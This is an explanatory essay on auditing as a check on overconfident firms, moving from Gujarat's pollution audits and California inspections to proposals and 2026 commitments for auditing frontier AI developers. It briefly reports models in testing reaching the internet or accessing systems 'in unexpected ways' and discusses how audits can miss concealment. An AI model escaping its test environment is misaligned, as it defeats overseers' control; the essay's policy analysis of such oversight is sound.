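An internal auditor can tell directors things that managers would rather keep quiet, but still works for the company. An outside auditor is usually less independent than it looks, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the work. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in India.

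### Polluters and their auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An auditor can serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and can lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But plants, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the results were unreliable. Some said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

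Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system paid about $480 on average.
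- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter received about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

The colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, most of them narrowly, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

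The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, which made a pass much more informative. Under the old system, auditors passed about 85% of readings but only about 56% were within the limits, so at least one pass in three was false. The same calculation gives about one in twelve under the new system.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

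Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Part of this estimate comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants seem to have improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Honest audits worked in Gujarat because plants expected the regulator to act on them. At BP's Texas City refinery, auditors also reported serious problems, but managers did not fix them.

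### Which changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some rechecking. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor assigned at random could take the higher fee and skip the work, or accept a bribe.

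The evidence on pay is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. Reports under the old system showed no such jump. Something else may have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that the bonus helped. Extra income alone doesn't explain this well, because firms that earned it still reported less truthfully on the other plants they audited.

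Overconfidence probably had little to do with the false reports, because a company that pays for an audit too cheap to include measurements has little interest in what they would show. The experiment therefore shows how to stop companies from buying false assurance, but it reveals less about what happens when an honest auditor contradicts a company that believes it is safe.

### Random inspections in California

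*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) comes a little closer to answering that question. It compared 409 firms in dangerous industries that California's safety regulator had randomly selected for inspection between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not selected. The inspectors worked for the state, so the firms neither chose nor paid them.

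Levine (2012) testified to Congress that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison firms and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers measured injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep better injury records, which can make safety appear to get worse.

Levine called the study a randomised trial, but the US Department of Labor disagreed in a review of the evidence. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the regulator's draw, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms to visit. The department rated the evidence "moderate", though it thought the inspections had caused at least part of the improvement.

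Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. If so, many firms may have been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves. Overconfidence would explain this neglect, because a firm that judged its risks correctly would already have taken those precautions, even if it cared only about its own costs.

However, only about $33,000 of the saving comes directly from lower insurance claims. The rest is based on executives' estimates of indirect costs such as lost production. The study also didn't measure what firms spent on improvements. It found no sign that inspections harmed firms, but its estimates were imprecise. The effect on sales could have been between a fall of 8.4% and a rise of 8.8%.

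The study also can't show whether inspections changed anyone's mind. Levine suggests that firms may have fixed the violations inspectors cited, learned something from the inspectors or become more aware of safety. Learning and awareness would correct a mistaken belief, but a firm could fix a violation just to avoid a fine.

Ordinary injuries are also a poor guide to rare disasters, as Texas City showed. An AI developer's most serious flaws may resemble the danger there more than the hazards California's inspectors found at small firms.

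### Paying auditors who find nothing

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, use game theory to show that paying auditors for each problem they find can backfire as a way to make them careful.

In their model, an auditor chooses between expensive methods that often detect unsafe behaviour and cheap ones that never do. AI companies see which methods the auditor has chosen, then decide whether to develop their systems safely. The government wants good auditing but can't tell good auditors from bad ones.

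Suppose good methods cost an auditor $1 million more than bad ones, and companies behave safely only when they face a good auditor. The government has $4 million to offer for each audit. It could pay in three ways:

- **The same fee for everyone.** A good auditor keeps $3 million and a bad one keeps $4 million, so auditors choose bad methods.
- **A reward for catching unsafe behaviour.** A good auditor deters the company from behaving unsafely, finds nothing and loses $1 million. A bad auditor also finds nothing but loses nothing, so auditors again choose bad methods.
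- **A fee that auditors lose if the government discovers that they missed something.** A good auditor keeps $3 million. If the government discovers half of all missed problems, a bad auditor expects to keep only $2 million, so auditors choose good methods.

Bova et al. call a reward for catching unsafe behaviour an "adversarial" incentive. They recommend the last arrangement, which they call "vigilant". That arrangement works only if the government can discover enough of what auditors miss, which is more than a quarter with the numbers above. If it discovered only a tenth, a bad auditor would expect to keep $3.6 million and would again do better than a good one.

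The accuracy bonus in Gujarat was similar to a vigilant incentive. Auditors could earn it at a clean plant as easily as at a dirty one, as long as their readings were right.

The model assumes that companies know whether they are behaving safely and change their behaviour when they face a good auditor. But an overconfident company might change nothing, because it thinks its system is already safe. A good auditor would then find plenty of flaws, and paying the auditor for each one could work quite well. Adversarial incentives are therefore most likely to fail with companies that are well informed and calculating.

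Bova et al. also found that their incentives had weaker effects when the AI market had about ten companies instead of 50. The frontier of AI development is at least that concentrated. They also warn that stricter auditing can slow companies down when the risk is low, and governments may not know how high the risk is until a technology is widely used.

### A plan for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues), published in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal for applying these ideas to AI. Under the proposal, independent organisations would verify what leading developers say about safety and security, and assess their practices against relevant standards. The auditors could be non-profits, specialist testing companies, or accounting and law firms. A lead auditor would take responsibility for each audit's conclusions and could hire specialists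 in fields such as biological weapons.

The proposal would have auditors examine the whole company, because an audit can be correct about one model and still mislead. For example, the public version of a model may have strong safeguards while staff use a more capable version with few. Certificates would also lapse when something important changes, since a company may change a filter the week after the audit.

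Audits would have four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some private documents | Gaps between documents and practice; most concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
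| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training and test logs, internal safety documents, interviews with staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Very elaborate deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

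Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

The lower and higher levels differ mostly in how they deal with deception. An overconfident company is honestly mistaken, so finding its errors may not take years of monitoring. But AAL-1 is probably too weak, because auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them, and staff who sincerely but wrongly believe that a safeguard works will be convincing.

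AAL-2 auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests, which should expose careless work and selective reporting. Repeating them would not reveal a flaw they were not designed to find. Under the proposal, auditors would also do extensive red-teaming and choose their own methods, which is more likely to expose such a flaw.

Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, and some work for a company that insures AI risks. They know the practical difficulties well, but their organisations could benefit from a larger market for audits.

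### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

In the earlier example, a check that caught 60% of serious flaws cost $2 million, and a company that put the risk of a flaw at 2% skipped it. If the check cost $1 million, that company would expect to gain $80,000 from it and might go ahead. Cheaper audits can therefore prevent some of the harm from overconfidence even if developers stay overconfident. Audit fees are small for the largest developers, and delay is likely to be a bigger concern for them. A smaller company might be unable to afford the fee.

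Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. An auditor who can copy a model's weights could leak them, and one who works for several developers could accidentally pass on trade secrets. Other industries handle this by having outsiders work on company premises or on monitored devices, under strict confidentiality agreements. Companies considering a merger, for example, let a separate team study sensitive documents and keep that team away from commercial decisions. METR's researchers have already spent weeks testing the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so close access is possible. Technical methods that would protect both the model and the auditor's tests are less developed. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

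Secrecy can also protect an auditor's tests. If a developer sees the questions, it may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the tests much less informative. The proposal would forbid companies to keep or train on an auditor's tests without permission.

The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem. Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in frontier AI safety testing probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. They suggest training academics and letting large professional firms work with small specialist ones. But many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for the developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but letting other team members own some if they disclose it.

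Relying on a few specialists also means one organisation's mistake can affect many developers. Irregular's tests let models from several companies reach the internet, and none of those companies noticed for months.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues think letting companies choose and pay their auditors is risky, and cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. They think an auditor's pay should not depend on its findings, but accept that this rule is not enough, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. AI auditors have another reason to be lenient, since a developer could refuse them access to its next model.

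The proposal doesn't settle who should pay instead. It mentions insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and customers in high-risk sectors, and calls for progress by the end of 2026. It requires the money to come from someone other than the company only at the more demanding levels. The most advanced developers could therefore meet its near-term goal, AAL-2, while still paying their own auditors.

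Evidence from Gujarat suggests this is a serious weakness. Gujarat already had certificates, limits on how long an auditor could serve a plant and severe penalties on paper, yet its audits were still largely worthless. The proposal relies on similar safeguards at the lower levels. It would add an oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors, which could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. The body might work better if it repeated some of the audits, as the engineering colleges did.

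The Gujarat reforms would be harder to copy in AI. The experiment had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so an auditor had little reason to please any particular plant. With only a handful of frontier developers, auditors would keep getting the same clients, even if a third party made the assignments. Specialists who hoped to work for a developer might also go easy on it.

Rechecking an AI audit is also harder. The colleges repeated the auditors' readings with the same equipment and procedures, usually within a couple of weeks, so a large difference was suspicious. Two AI auditors could disagree about a model in good faith, or agree because both missed the same flaw. An oversight body could test auditors more objectively by planting flaws. It could have a developer prepare a model with a known problem, include it among the genuine models an auditor checks, and base part of the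 auditor's pay on finding the problem.

### What companies must do, and what they have promised

The most prominent commitment to outside auditing is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord set no dates. On 3 December, the White House announced some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

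- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it will aim for an independent committee of its board to meet and review whether it is complying with the accord.

The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Several of these companies disclosed incidents of this kind between July and September.

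The commitments don't specify when the auditors must finish. Even an AAL-1 audit usually takes weeks or months, so a board committee that meets in January may well have no audit results to discuss. The accord is also not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty under it. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

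The table compares the announced commitments with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | Not specified |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Rarely | Yes, for 20% of readings | Not specified |
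| Do accurate auditors earn more? | No | Yes, in the second year | Not specified |
| Can a bad result lead to a penalty? | Yes, from the regulator | Yes, from the regulator | None under the accord |

As announced, the accord has more in common with the system that failed. But the companies may be more interested in the results than Gujarat's plants were, particularly after the incidents in their hacking tests. An auditor could help a company that wants to find its mistakes, even without the safeguards needed for one that doesn't. Companies could show they want this by publishing their auditors' terms of engagement and a date for the findings.

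State laws in the United States have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relied on companies' own safety policies rather than compulsory audits. Brundage and colleagues note that such laws contain few substantive safety standards, so even an auditor with full access might only be able to check whether a company follows its own rules. A company that overrates its safeguards could pass by following rules that are too weak. Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

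The European Union's code of practice calls for more outside scrutiny than the laws in California and New York. Companies that sign it agree, with exceptions, to independent evaluation before a model's release and further outside checks afterward. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to meet its obligations under the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

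The code's exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a company loses little if the shortage continues. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping a list of qualified evaluators who are available.

### Liability and insurance

Liability increases *L*, the loss in the checking formula, but the company still multiplies that loss by its own estimate of the risk. If it is certain that its safeguards work, even an enormous potential bill will have little effect. Liability can therefore make a company take harm to outsiders into account without correcting its mistaken belief about the risk.

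Insurance can help because the insurer makes its own estimate of the risk. Suppose, as before, that a serious flaw would cost $100 million if it shipped and $10 million to fix, and that a $2 million check catches 60% of such flaws. The true risk is 10%, but the company thinks it is 2%. An insurer offers to cover the whole loss for a premium equal to the loss it expects, with nothing added for costs or profit. The table shows how the company would then judge the check.

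| How the insurer sets the premium | Premium without the check | Premium with the check | Value the company sees in the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses the company's estimate of 2% | $2 million | $0.8 million | −$0.9 million |
| It makes its own accurate estimate of 10% | $10 million | $4 million | +$3.9 million |
| It estimates 10% but ignores checks | $10 million | $10 million | −$2.1 million |

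When the insurer makes its own estimate of the risk and charges less if the company checks, the company runs the check to save $6 million on its premium, even though it still believes the risk is only 2%. If the insurer accepts the company's estimate, the company is no more likely to check than it would be without insurance. If the premium doesn't depend on whether the company checks, insurance makes the problem worse, because the company no longer bears the loss that checking would prevent.

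An overconfident company that expects to lose only $2 million will think an accurate premium of $10 million is five times too high, and will prefer to go without insurance. Insurance will therefore help the companies that need it most only if someone else requires them to buy it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI services should require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. Large customers could do the same.

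Insurers may also find it hard to estimate the risk better than the company does. They usually rely on records of past losses, which barely exist for frontier AI, and some have started to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. An independent audit could give them better information, and a discount for audited companies would give developers a reason to buy one. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor could simply repeat the developer's own estimate. Insurers who paid for the audits themselves would have a strong interest in accurate results, because they would lose money if the auditor underestimated the risk.

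No insurer could cover the worst catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for ordinary risks from AI products already in use, and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing more powerful models. A regulator might have to estimate those uncertain risks or require checks directly.

Some people have proposed protecting developers from certain lawsuits if they submit to audits. This would encourage audits, but companies would lose less from flaws that auditors miss, so they might do less of other kinds of checking. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad exemption in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

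Auditors face legal risks. A developer whose share price falls after a critical report might sue, and most AI auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. Auditors could therefore refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where an independent view is most valuable. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. The protection would need to be narrow, because auditors with nothing to lose from missing a flaw would have little reason to look hard for one.
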